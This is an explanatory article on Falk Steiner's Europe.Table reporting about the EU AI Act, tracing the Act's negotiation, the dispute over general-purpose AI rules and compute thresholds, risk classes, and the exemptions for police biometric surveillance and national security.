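# Falk Steiner's reporting on the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

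## Who Falk Steiner is and how the AI Act was negotiated

Falk Steiner is a German journalist who covers digital policy, including data protection, cybersecurity, copyright and the regulation of online platforms. From 2021 he reported on these subjects for Europe.Table, a subscription briefing on EU policy that Table.Media publishes in Berlin. He also followed the AI Act there, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its official name is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and in German it is called the KI-Verordnung. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Act prohibits some uses of AI, puts duties on the providers and users of "high-risk" systems, and sets separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT.

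### Career

Before Europe.Table, Steiner had moved between journalism and policy work. He studied political science in Bonn and Berlin, then spent six years in Berlin as a correspondent for Deutschlandfunk, the national public radio station. He then joined the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large private foundation that runs policy projects, as a senior expert on digitalisation. These details come from his profile on reframe[Tech], one of the foundation's project sites. Another profile, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Falk Steiner*, also lists work for Zeit, Spiegel, Tagesspiegel and taz, and posts at the Federation of German Consumer Organisations, which lobbies for consumers, and the Brunswick Group, a consultancy that advises companies on communications and public affairs. Neither profile gives years, so the order of the posts is unclear.

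At the foundation, he and Viktoria Grzymek wrote a policy brief, *Digital Sovereignty as a European public good*, for the German Council presidency of 2020. The brief begins with the complaint that "digital sovereignty" was a very vague term, even though it was a declared goal of that presidency.

By the time he reported on the AI Act, Steiner had worked for a consumer lobby and for a firm with corporate clients, and both kinds of organisation try to influence laws like this one. He also continued to cover his former employer, the consumer federation. His author archive at Table.Media, *Falk Steiner*, includes a piece of 28 October 2021 on the federation's criticism of the German government. The federation found that the government had only partly carried out the advice of its own Data Ethics Commission, a panel of 16 experts who had made proposals on data and AI two years earlier.

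### His articles on the Act

Steiner's earliest dated byline in the English-language archive is from 13 September 2021, almost five months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and the archive continues until at least 27 March 2024. Europe.Table probably launched after the proposal too. Steiner welcomed readers to its 42nd edition on 13 October 2021, which suggests a launch in mid-August if the briefing came out every working day.

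At least four articles with his byline deal with the Act, all of them in Europe.Table:

- 31 October 2021: "Council: progress on DSA, DMA, DGA, AI and e-privacy regulation", from the member states' first months of work on the proposal.
- 31 March 2022: "Digital supervisory regime: Pay up, please?", on enforcement, while Parliament and Council were still forming their positions.
- 14 September 2023: "AI: Von der Leyen wants global commission", from the closed negotiations between the institutions.
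- 2 October 2023: "AI Act: Berlin wants two-tier all-purpose AI regulation", from the same negotiations, on what the German government wanted for general-purpose AI.

Because of the paywall, non-subscribers can read only the opening lines of each article. These establish the subject and usually the angle, but not whom Steiner quoted or what he concluded. A search of heise online, the German technology news site, found no articles by him on the Act.

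The archive has nothing by Steiner on the AI Act from the weeks around the deal of December 2023. Its ten pieces by him between 4 December 2023 and 17 January 2024 are about pornography portals, Meta's new network Threads, the media freedom law and other matters. Europe.Table did cover the deal, but the free part of those articles shows no author, and they do not appear in his listing. A few weeks later his colleague Corinna Visser wrote "AI Act could fail in the Council", which Table.Media's *Digital policy* page shows next to Steiner's reporting on platform law. When Parliament voted on both the AI Act and the European Media Freedom Act on 13 March 2024, Steiner wrote up the vote on media freedom. Other people at the briefing seem to have been covering the AI Act by then, though the German-language edition may hold pieces of his that the English one lacks.

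### From the proposal to two negotiating positions

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive needs national laws to carry it out. In nearly all cases, only the Commission can propose either. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 governments, each work out their own position and must then adopt the same text.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal followed a white paper of February 2020, and the Council took until 6 December 2022 to settle its position, or "general approach" (Pingen 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). In the Council, officials from the member states first go through a proposal in working groups. The draft then goes to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU, and finally to the ministers. In November 2021,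 Steiner described these last two steps for another law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates how online platforms deal with illegal and harmful content. Coreper was to approve the draft on 17 November, and the ministers were to adopt it formally on 25 November as the basis for negotiations with Parliament.

The AI Act reached that point more than a year after the DSA. When Steiner wrote about it on 31 October 2021, the negotiations were near the start. The DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a set of competition rules for the largest platforms, were by then nearly ready for negotiations with Parliament, according to the summary on Table.Media's *Digital policy* page. On AI, member states had taken "the first steps". Steiner partly credited the new momentum to the European Council, which brings together heads of state and government and had met on 21 and 22 October. By April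 2022 Parliament had approved the final compromise on a third law, the Data Governance Act (DGA), by 501 votes to 12, while the Council was still eight months from a position on AI.

In his article of 31 March 2022, Steiner wrote that the DMA, the DSA and the AI Act would all be of doubtful effect without enforcement, and that each of the three drafts assigned enforcement differently. The concern came from experience with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Under the GDPR, the authority of the country where a company has its EU headquarters takes the lead, and for many of the largest American platforms that country is Ireland. Steiner knew the system's weak points well, since Irish proceedings against Meta and TikTok appear throughout his archive. He was right to raise the question early, as governance of the AI Act was still being negotiated in December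 2023. Under the final text, national authorities supervise most AI systems and the Commission supervises general-purpose models.

In its general approach, the Council narrowed the definition of an AI system to software built with machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based methods. It also wanted to let police use facial recognition in public spaces in many cases, a point in the headline of heise online's *AI Regulation*.

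Parliament settled its position on 14 June 2023. Its internal market and civil liberties committees had prepared the text together under two rapporteurs, the members who steer a law through Parliament. They were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. The full Parliament passed the committees' version unchanged by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as Table.Media reported in *AI Act* (2023).

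### The trilogue

Once Parliament and the Council each had a position, the trilogue could begin. The EU treaties provide for up to three readings of a law in Parliament and Council. To avoid most of them, negotiators for the two institutions meet behind closed doors, with the Commission's help, and try to agree on a text that both can adopt at first reading. Article 294, the treaty article on lawmaking, does not mention these meetings, which rest on a joint declaration of 2007. The Council of the EU calls the talks "informal" in its own papers, such as *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), on a later amendment of the Act. The negotiators work through a long table with columns for the Commission's proposal, Parliament's version, the Council's version and the compromise.

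Because the meetings are closed, reporters depend on leaked papers, participants who talk, and politicians' public statements. Steiner's article of 14 September 2023 draws on a public speech, the annual State of the European Union address that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had given in Strasbourg the day before. Steiner reported that she called for Europe to exploit the opportunities of AI and also wanted it to be a "global pioneer for civil rights in the digital world". He then turned to the AI Act, which was still under negotiation.

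The "global commission" in his headline was a panel of scientists, technology companies and independent experts that von der Leyen asked for in the speech. Her model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. A panel like that informs governments and cannot license or forbid anything, though the headline is easy to misread as describing a world regulator. The panel was not part of the AI Act, so the trilogue did not depend on it. The phrase "so-called artificial intelligence" in Steiner's opening may only be a translator's rendering of *sogenannte*, which German writers often use neutrally, although the phrase sounds sceptical in English.

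A day later he reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would open its first EU office in Dublin, with staff for legal and security matters among others. On 2 October he published an article on the German government's paper on general-purpose AI. The Council had fixed its position ten months earlier, and Germany, one of its largest members, was now asking to discuss part of it again in the middle of the trilogue.

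The negotiations ended at the fifth meeting, in December. A Council of the EU paper (2023) for the negotiators lists twelve topics on which the presidency hoped for a "provisional agreement at political level". Three came with separate compromise proposals: general-purpose AI, governance, and the Commission's powers to issue more detailed rules later. Table.Media reported in *Trilogue on AI Act goes into extra time* (2023) that the negotiators broke off after 22 hours and arranged to resume at nine on Friday morning, 8 December. They reached agreement late that day and announced it at a press conference around midnight, which is presumably why some chronologies, including the Austrian regulator RTR's, date the deal to 9 December.

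### From political agreement to law

The negotiators had reached a set of decisions that night, but much of the legal text still had to be written. Politicians in a trilogue settle whether to ban a practice, with what exceptions, or how high a fine should be. Each decision must then be turned into articles, definitions and recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) that fit the rest of a very long document. Experts from the three institutions do this at what is called the "technical level" in Brussels, as Henning explained in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten* for the German news site netzpolitik.org.

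The terms of a deal can change before the law is published. The European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, gives fines ranging from 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover down to 7.5 million or 1.5 per cent. In the Act as published, the lowest tier is 7.5 million or 1 per cent.

That is a small change, and there were accusations of larger ones. On 10 December 2023, Table.Media warned in *Political agreement on the AI Act* (2023) that a lot of technical work remained and that Germany might not like the outcome. On 12 January 2024, it reported in *AI Act* (2024) a complaint from Svenja Hahn, a member of Parliament for Germany's liberal FDP who followed the law for her political group. Hahn said the Spanish Council presidency had ensured that the written text departed from the trilogue agreement on crucial points, above all on biometric recognition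 in public spaces. She openly opposed the compromise on that subject, so her account is that of a party to the dispute. Still, such a dispute can arise only because negotiators agree on the deal before its wording is settled.

The governments also still had to approve the text, and in January their approval was not certain. In the Council, a law like this needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a no. Visser reported that Germany and France had not taken a clear position, and the two countries together have about a third of the population. A few more hesitant governments could have blocked the Act. On 2 February 2024, all 27 ambassadors in Coreper backed it. Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* described the Act as entering its final stages, with Parliament's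 committees next.

Parliament passed the law on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (figures from Wedel, 2024, *Rechtliche Rahmenbedingungen für KI in der EU*). Abstentions had fallen by almost half since the June 2023 vote, while votes both for and against had risen. Lawyer-linguists then revised the wording in the EU's 24 official languages, and the Council adopted the Act on 21 May. The Act was signed on 13 June 2024, the date in its official title. It appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August, according to the legislation tracker in Taylor Wessing's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

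The Act's duties were to take effect in stages after it entered into force. Although an EU regulation applies directly, member states still need some national law, at least to name the authorities that enforce it. They had until August 2025 to name them. The German government's bill to do this, the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), dates from March 2026, four years after Steiner's article on who would enforce the Act. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that an amending regulation published on 24 July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products.

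## Risk classes and the dispute over general-purpose AI

The Act sorts AI systems into several risk classes according to what people use them for. The high-risk duties that the EU postponed in July 2026 apply to one of these classes. General-purpose models have no fixed use, so they did not fit this scheme, and the EU institutions argued until December 2023 about how to add them. Steiner's article of 2 October 2023 covers Germany's part in that argument.

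### The classes

As adopted in 2024, Article 5 of the Act prohibits eight practices. One is social scoring, where an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and then treats them badly in unrelated matters. The article also prohibits live face recognition by police, with exceptions, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

High-risk systems are legal, but most of the Act's duties apply to them. A system can enter this class by two routes:

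- **Regulated products (Article 6(1)).** The AI is a product under certain other EU laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to check the product before sale. Plattform Lernende Systeme (2024), a German expert network on AI, gives the rules on medical devices as an example.
- **Listed uses (Article 6(2) and Annex III).** The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and social benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only specific uses within each area count. Software that grades exams is on the list, for example, but software that helps a teacher plan lessons is not.

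Article 50 adds transparency duties. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must normally disclose it. These duties can apply alongside those for high-risk systems, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants has to meet both. The Act leaves nearly all other AI systems alone, including spam filters and the AI in most video games.

### The exemption for minor tasks

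A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk class. Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it has no material influence on a decision. The system must also fit at least one of four descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
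- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, however small its task. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. The negotiators had settled the rule on profiling by autumn 2023, according to a newsletter from the consultancy Publyon.

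The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasons before it sells the system, and the 2024 text also requires it to register the system in an EU database. An article in Verfassungsblog (2024), a German blog on constitutional law, objected that the exceptions could let dangerous systems escape regulation. The rule on profiling answers much of this objection, since many of the listed uses involve evaluating individuals. It doesn't address providers that misjudge their own products, so the database matters in those cases because it lets outsiders see who has claimed the exemption. When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that later postponed the high-risk duties, it wanted to reduce this registration work, as a Bundestag document on the proposal shows.

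### Example: sorting job applications

Annex III lists AI for recruitment, including tools that analyse and filter job applications. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format, or files them by vacancy, performs a narrow procedural task and can be exempt. A tool that ranks applicants by how well they are likely to do the job profiles them, so it is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

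Several organisations may share responsibility for such a tool. Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser who worked on the Act, gives the example of a general-purpose model that the software company SAP builds into a recruitment product for Hamburg's city hall. The model's developer must document it and help SAP comply. SAP becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it gives the model an intended purpose. It must manage foreseeable risks, check its data, make human oversight possible and ensure that the system keeps logs. The city is the "deployer", the Act's word for a professional user. It must follow SAP's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the tool and tell applicants about its use. As a public body, it must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using the tool.

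SAP can do its part only if it knows enough about the model. The 2023 dispute was partly about whether the law should force the model's maker to share that information.

### Models without a purpose

The same language model can write a birthday card or rank job applicants. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models. Under it, only the company that turned the model into a recruitment tool would clearly have had high-risk duties. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) recount in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the popularity of ChatGPT then surprised EU legislators.

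The Council had begun to work on the gap before ChatGPT appeared. Under the Czech presidency in the second half of 2022, it considered applying all the high-risk duties to general-purpose AI that could serve high-risk purposes, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). That is hard to carry out, since a provider would have to assess the risks of uses it does not know about. The Council's general approach let a provider avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith.

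In June 2023, Parliament took a different approach and put duties on every "foundation model", its term for large models that others build on, regardless of the risk class of the eventual use. The trilogue therefore had to reconcile the two approaches.

### Steiner's report on the German paper

Steiner (2023) published his article about the German government's paper on 2 October, before two rounds of negotiations planned for that month. The full text, signed with his initials "fst", is in that day's Table.Media briefing, *Fico wins + Sánchez’ turn + Green party list*. He wrote that ChatGPT and other systems, including the German company Aleph Alpha's model Luminous, had intensified the debate.

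The two tiers in Steiner's headline were applications and models. For applications, the German government wanted regulation to begin "where risks concretely arise" and where someone can control them. For the underlying models, it mainly wanted to make best practices mandatory. It also wanted to put as much as possible in the Act itself rather than in later rules.

It was difficult to draw the line between models and applications, and Steiner called the German government vague on this point. In its paper, the government proposed regulating general-purpose AI as an application if it was already available for concrete uses and people could use it "without requiring further steps or specific expertise". This would presumably have included ChatGPT, but it would have excluded a bare model that only a software developer can put to use.

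Steiner called this a "trick" and explained that Berlin wanted to stop providers of general-purpose AI from escaping responsibility with a simple clause excluding high-risk uses. Providers might have to label their output, disclose systemic risks, and show that they had collected their data lawfully, whatever the use. But around fifteen industry associations asked in a joint letter that developers be able to prohibit high-risk uses or limit their liability for what others did. The Brussels news service Agence Europe reported the letter shortly before the October talks.

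The German position was stricter than the phrase "best practices" suggests, at least for finished products like ChatGPT. Steiner also noted that a group around France had made its own proposals and that Germany had not yet joined it.

Steiner's archive has no article on general-purpose AI from the rest of the trilogue. In October and November he wrote mostly about the Digital Services Act and a proposed law against child sexual abuse material, and on 1 December he covered the deal on the Cyber Resilience Act.

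### Berlin, Paris and Rome

By the end of October, Germany wanted closer cooperation on AI with France and Italy, as Table.Media's *States coordinate on regulation of AI* (2023) reported. Meanwhile, the Spanish Council presidency was working on a tiered approach with stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models, and an agreement seemed close after the trilogue of 24 October. Then France, Germany and other member states opposed it, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. On 13 November, Table.Media described the outcome of the talks as uncertain.

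A week later, news emerged of a joint paper by the three governments. According to Orrick's *The Artificial Intelligence Act of the European Union (AI Act)* (2024), they wanted to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology, and to subject foundation models to "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, initially without sanctions. The mandatory part was a "model card", a document describing a model's capabilities and limits.

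The joint paper clearly continues the approach of the German paper from October, since both place binding rules on applications and softer ones on models. But under the October paper the state would make best practices mandatory, while the joint paper relied on companies' own codes and postponed any penalty. A reader of Steiner's article alone would probably have expected Germany to settle between France and Parliament, but seven weeks later it had endorsed a position that Parliament would not accept.

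### The case for binding duties and the case against

Industry's main argument was that a model does no harm until someone uses it, and that the Act already covered the dangerous uses. The German AI Association (2023) supported the three governments and wanted the Act to remain the technology-neutral product safety law that the Commission had proposed.

The think tank Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* argued that applying every duty in full to every model provider would strengthen the companies already ahead, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Aleph Alpha and its French counterpart Mistral pressed their governments for lighter rules, and supporters of the joint paper hoped that Europe could still produce competitors to the American companies.

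Google objected to the tiers themselves. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a paper for the negotiators, Google warned against overlapping layers of duties and against thresholds that might measure risk badly. Google had an interest in lighter rules, but the consumer organisation BEUC, which wanted stronger ones, also found the tiered approach unclear and complex, according to Agence Europe's *BEUC concerned about outcome of potential final round of inter-institutional negotiations*.

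Supporters of binding duties replied that a fault in a model spreads to every product built on it, and that the companies building those products often cannot find or fix it. Jascha Bareis wrote in December 2023 that the joint paper meant lofty principles without outside checks or penalties. He cited a letter to the German government in which AI experts warned that a weakened Act would be a "historic failure". Germany's data protection authorities also called for regulation of the models, according to Table.Media.

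Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in Parliament, wrote in a comment quoted by Fortune (2023) that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, and that Parliament was asking for exactly those. If so, the disagreement was less about what companies should do than about whether anyone could punish them for not doing it.

The competition argument works against uniform duties but not against tiered ones. Daniel Privitera, who headed the Center for AI Risks and Impacts (KIRA), told Visser in an interview for Table.Media that strict rules should apply only to the strongest models. He also thought that letting American developers write their own rules would harm Europe. Table.Media's guest article *Base model regulation in the AI Act* (13 December 2023) argued that two tiers would help European start-ups and would not hurt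 Aleph Alpha. That seems right for start-ups that build on someone else's model, because they need its documentation to meet their own duties. This dependence also weakens the objection that models are harmless until used, since the company using a model often cannot judge it.

### The final two tiers

The deal of December 2023 has two tiers, one for ordinary general-purpose models and one for the most powerful ones. The risk classes still apply to whatever people build with either. The two tiers in Steiner's headline were different and referred to Berlin's earlier distinction between applications and models.

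Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

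The Act presumes a systemic risk when the computing used to train a model exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models estimates this total as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the text raises the total to about 1.2 × 10^25, which exceeds it.

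Computing power is a rough measure of danger, as Google's criticism implied, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount. The Act partly accounts for this by letting the Commission change the threshold or designate a model below it, and by letting the provider of a model above it argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

The three governments got some of what they wanted. Providers can rely on codes of practice to show that they comply until technical standards are ready, but they still have legal duties and face fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Part of the exclusion clause that Berlin distrusted also survived. If a provider clearly rules out turning its AI system into a high-risk one, and a customer does so anyway, the provider need not hand over the documentation for that system, though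 the duties on the underlying model still apply.

### Germany's decision

Germany now had to decide whether to vote for a text that differed from what it had asked for. Steiner does not appear to have covered this decision.

On 23 January 2024, Table.Media reported that governments and members of Parliament had little time to check a document of almost 900 pages, and that the German government was divided over it. The Social Democrats and Greens supported the compromise, but their liberal coalition partner, the FDP, resisted it. Volker Wissing's digital ministry was the main opponent. By 29 January the Chancellery had stepped in, according to Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024).

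By then, even industry was unsure that it wanted the Act to fail. The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband, 2024), which had backed the three governments in November, still criticised parts of the text, especially the definition of AI. But it feared that failure might do more damage, since the European elections and the formation of a new Commission could leave companies uncertain for months.

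Wissing gave way on 30 January. Table.Media reported that the economics and justice ministries, which led on the Act, had announced that Germany would vote yes that Friday. Wissing's party, the FDP, also ran the justice ministry, so he was not simply speaking for his party against the other two. "I campaigned until the very end for more innovation-friendly rules," he said in a statement quoted by Bloomberg (2024), and he promised to use all the discretion the Act left to avoid double regulation. That promise concerned how Germany would apply the law, and it is hard to see what changes he had won in the text.

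Bertuzzi (2024) writes in *EU* that Wissing was isolated in the coalition and had to drop his opposition, and that Germany's decision tipped the balance against France, which was still holding out. France also voted yes in the unanimous Coreper vote of 2 February.

### What has become of the rules

The deal had nearly failed over the rules on general-purpose models, but they took effect on schedule in August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

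Under the original timetable, set out in Grass's presentation on Germany's implementation, most of the Act was to apply from 2 August 2026, with a further year for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A document from the Austrian Parliament shows that the Commission also proposed that its AI Office supervise many of the systems built on general-purpose models.

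For the recruitment tool, the developer of a new general-purpose model already has to document the model for SAP, while SAP and Hamburg have until December 2027 to meet the high-risk duties.

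## Biometric surveillance and the exemptions for police and security services

Police use of face recognition was one of the hardest subjects in the trilogue. Parliament wanted to ban live face recognition in public spaces, while most governments wanted to keep it for their police. The final Act bans it with exceptions, and the ban has applied since February 2025. The rules for using face recognition to search recordings are looser and are among the high-risk duties that the EU has postponed to December 2027. There is no known article by Steiner on this part of the Act.

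### The types of system

Remote biometric identification means finding out who someone is, without their active involvement, by comparing their face or another physical trait, such as their gait, with a database. The Commission's proposal also specified that the system's user does not know beforehand whether the person will be present, according to the FIREU Newsletter of the European University Viadrina. Identification is "real-time" if the recording, comparison and match follow one another without significant delay. Any later search is "post" identification. A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner is not covered, because it only checks that one person is who they claim to be.

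Biometric categorisation sorts people into groups by their physical traits, and can do so without revealing their names. Article 5 prohibits systems that use such traits to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. But police may categorise biometric data, and anyone may label or filter lawfully acquired image collections.

Emotion recognition systems infer feelings or intentions from a face, voice or other biometric data. The AI Act bans them only in workplaces and schools, so police and border guards can still use them, though the Act classifies them as high-risk. Parliament had voted to ban police and border use too, as rights groups noted in a statement on EUbusiness.

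### Live identification in four texts

The law firm Osborne Clarke has published the three negotiating texts side by side. On live identification in public spaces, they compare with the final Act as follows:

| Text | Permitted purposes | Suspects police may look for |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Finding victims of crime and missing children; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; finding suspects | 32 types of offence from the law on the European arrest warrant, with a maximum sentence of at least three years |
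| Council, December 2022 | The same, plus threats to health and critical infrastructure; the threat need not be imminent | The same, plus other offences chosen by national law, with a maximum of at least five years |
| Parliament, June 2023 | None | None |
| Final Act, 2024 | Finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack; finding suspects | 16 types of offence, with a maximum of at least four years |

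The Council's version gave the authorities the most freedom. According to heise online, it would also have let them identify people who refuse to give their name during an identity check or cannot prove who they are. Prisons and border control areas would not have counted as public spaces. Both points remain in the recitals of the final Act.

Parliament's ban covered private companies as well as police. Its position also prohibited predictive policing, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*.

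The final Article 5 is much closer to the Commission's proposal. It halves the list of offences but allows searches for missing adults. Before police can use live identification, their member state must pass a law permitting it. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get authorisation for each use from a court or an independent authority. They can search only for specific people, within limits of time and place. In an emergency they may start without authorisation, but they must apply for it within 24 hours and delete the data if it is refused.

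Zulehner (2024), in a thesis on face recognition under the Act, found the ban less strict than it looks because its scope is limited and its exemptions are broad. For example, it applies only to law enforcement. A shop that scans its customers' faces does not violate the ban, though it has to comply with the GDPR, which usually forbids such scanning without explicit consent.

### Searching recordings

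The Commission's proposal classed biometric searches of recordings as high-risk but did not require a court's permission. Parliament wanted to ban such searches unless a judge approved them and they were strictly necessary to investigate a specific serious crime that had already happened.

Article 26(10) of the final Act is a weaker version of Parliament's rule. Police who search recordings for a suspect or a convicted person must ask for authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. An administrative authority can grant it and need not be independent, though a court must be able to review its decision. The search must relate to a specific offence, but there is no list of offences and no minimum sentence. Police need no authorisation to identify an unknown suspect for the first time if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The article forbids untargeted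 searches that have no link to an offence, the threat of one or a missing person.

In both kinds of search, police cannot make a decision with adverse legal consequences for someone, such as an arrest, based on a match alone.

### Example: a theft at a railway station

Suppose German police have a photograph of a man they suspect of stealing luggage at a station. They want the station's cameras to raise an alarm when he next walks past.

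Under Article 5, no court could authorise this search. German law punishes theft with up to five years in prison, which is above the four-year threshold, but theft is not among the 16 types of offence. The Commission's proposal would also have ruled out the search, since ordinary theft is not on the longer list. Under the Council's text, Germany could have added theft by national law.

The police can instead run his photograph through last week's footage to find out where he went. Under Article 26(10), they would need authorisation within 48 hours and would have to limit the search to what the theft investigation strictly requires. If they did not know who he was and had only a picture of him taking a suitcase, they would not need authorisation to compare that picture with a police database. Until December 2027, national law and the EU's rules on police data govern such searches.

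The Act does not specify how old footage must be for a search to count as "post" rather than "real-time". Its definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so police could not avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. They could presumably search footage from the day before, so the delay would do little to protect someone who attended a demonstration that day.

### What the governments asked for, and Hahn's objection

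Soon after the December 2023 deal, Henning published a trilogue document containing the member states' demands, which included emotion recognition, biometric analysis of recordings and automatic sorting of people by ethnicity. It was not yet clear which demands had succeeded. The final Act grants much of what the member states wanted. Police can use emotion recognition and search recordings, and the ban on categorisation has an exception for law enforcement.

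In January 2024, Svenja Hahn of the FDP blamed the Spanish presidency for departures from the trilogue agreement. She called its conduct "unspeakable", according to Table.Media. She was objecting to a draft of 22 December, two weeks after the deal. Biometric Update reported that she regarded the draft's loopholes for face recognition as an attack on civil rights.

The evidence on searches of recordings supports her. The European Parliament announced in its press release on the deal that police could search recordings only for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime. Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* described the same limit. The adopted Article 26(10) omits the word "serious".

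Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member of Parliament, wrote in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* that even the publicly announced limit to serious offences had since been dropped. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, objected in March 2024 that the vague "threat" of an offence could now be enough to justify a search.

The limit was probably part of the deal, because both accounts describe it, although a press release is not a record of what the negotiators agreed and Parliament had an interest in presenting the deal as strict. The limit would have prevented police from searching the recordings for the luggage thief. It is less certain who removed it, because the accusation against the Spanish presidency comes from an opponent of the compromise. Parliament also had the final wording when it voted in March.

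### Military, defence and national security

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private contractor. If an intelligence service searched the station's live cameras for a foreign agent, the Act would not require a court's approval, although national law might.

The Commission had proposed exempting only military systems. The governments added defence and national security in the Council's general approach. A document from the time of the Czech presidency in 2022, quoted by Biometric Update, already treated national security as outside the Act and cited this as a reason to keep national security out of a separate international treaty on AI.

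France led the campaign to loosen the rules for security authorities, according to Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. The journalists analysed more than 100 documents from Coreper meetings and spoke to people who attended. They found that other governments had also pushed for the changes.

Governments could defend the national security exemption by citing the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state alone. But the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2020, in a case on stored phone and internet data, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. Article 2(3) of the Act also exempts only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act applies if the police borrow an intelligence service's software for a criminal investigation.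 This limit is difficult to enforce because intelligence services rarely disclose which systems they use or who else has access to them.

### The arguments over police use

The governments justified live identification by pointing to emergencies. If someone has abducted a child or is about to attack a crowd, an alarm from a station camera may help within minutes, while a search of recordings may come too late. They defended searching recordings on the grounds that officers already watch footage to find suspects, and software does the same work faster. The German government opposed live identification but wanted EU law to leave room for evaluating evidence in this way, as Basic Thinking (2023) reported.

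Civil-rights groups replied that police cannot look for one face in a crowd without scanning all the others. They warned in Humanistische Union's *Offener Brief* (March 2024) that the exceptions would invite governments across Europe to expand surveillance of public spaces. Breyer had argued after the Council's decision that thousands of victims and suspects are being sought at any time, which could justify permanent scanning.

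Errors are a further difficulty. The expected number of false alarms is

false alarms = people scanned × false-match rate

If the police are looking for one suspect among 100,000 people who pass through a station in a day, and the software wrongly matches one in 10,000, they get about ten false alarms and at most one correct match. A longer list of wanted people usually produces more false alarms, because the software compares each passer-by with more faces.

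Breyer's warning fits the Council's text better than the final Act. Police now need authorisation for each live use, within limits of time and place, and a permanent search for everyone on a wanted list would not meet those conditions. However, the Act does not cap the number of authorisations, so how often police can use the technology depends largely on how readily courts grant them. The objection is stronger for recordings, because police can search them over any offence, the authorising body may be part of the administration, and the cameras have already filmed everyone who passed.

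### Germany's promise and its later plans

The coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and FDP that took office in December 2021 had promised stricter limits than the Act imposed. The parties wrote in their coalition agreement that biometric recognition in public spaces "must be ruled out under European law", as quoted by Biometric Update.

Steiner covered this agreement but did not mention the promise in the openings of his articles. In "Digital: Departure with Europe", of 24 November 2021, he emphasised that the coalition wanted to pursue its digital policy within a European framework. The promise fits that description, since the parties wanted an EU ban rather than a German one. Two weeks earlier, he had written about a European Parliament committee's report on AI and predicted disputes over some of its points, which he did not name in his opening lines.

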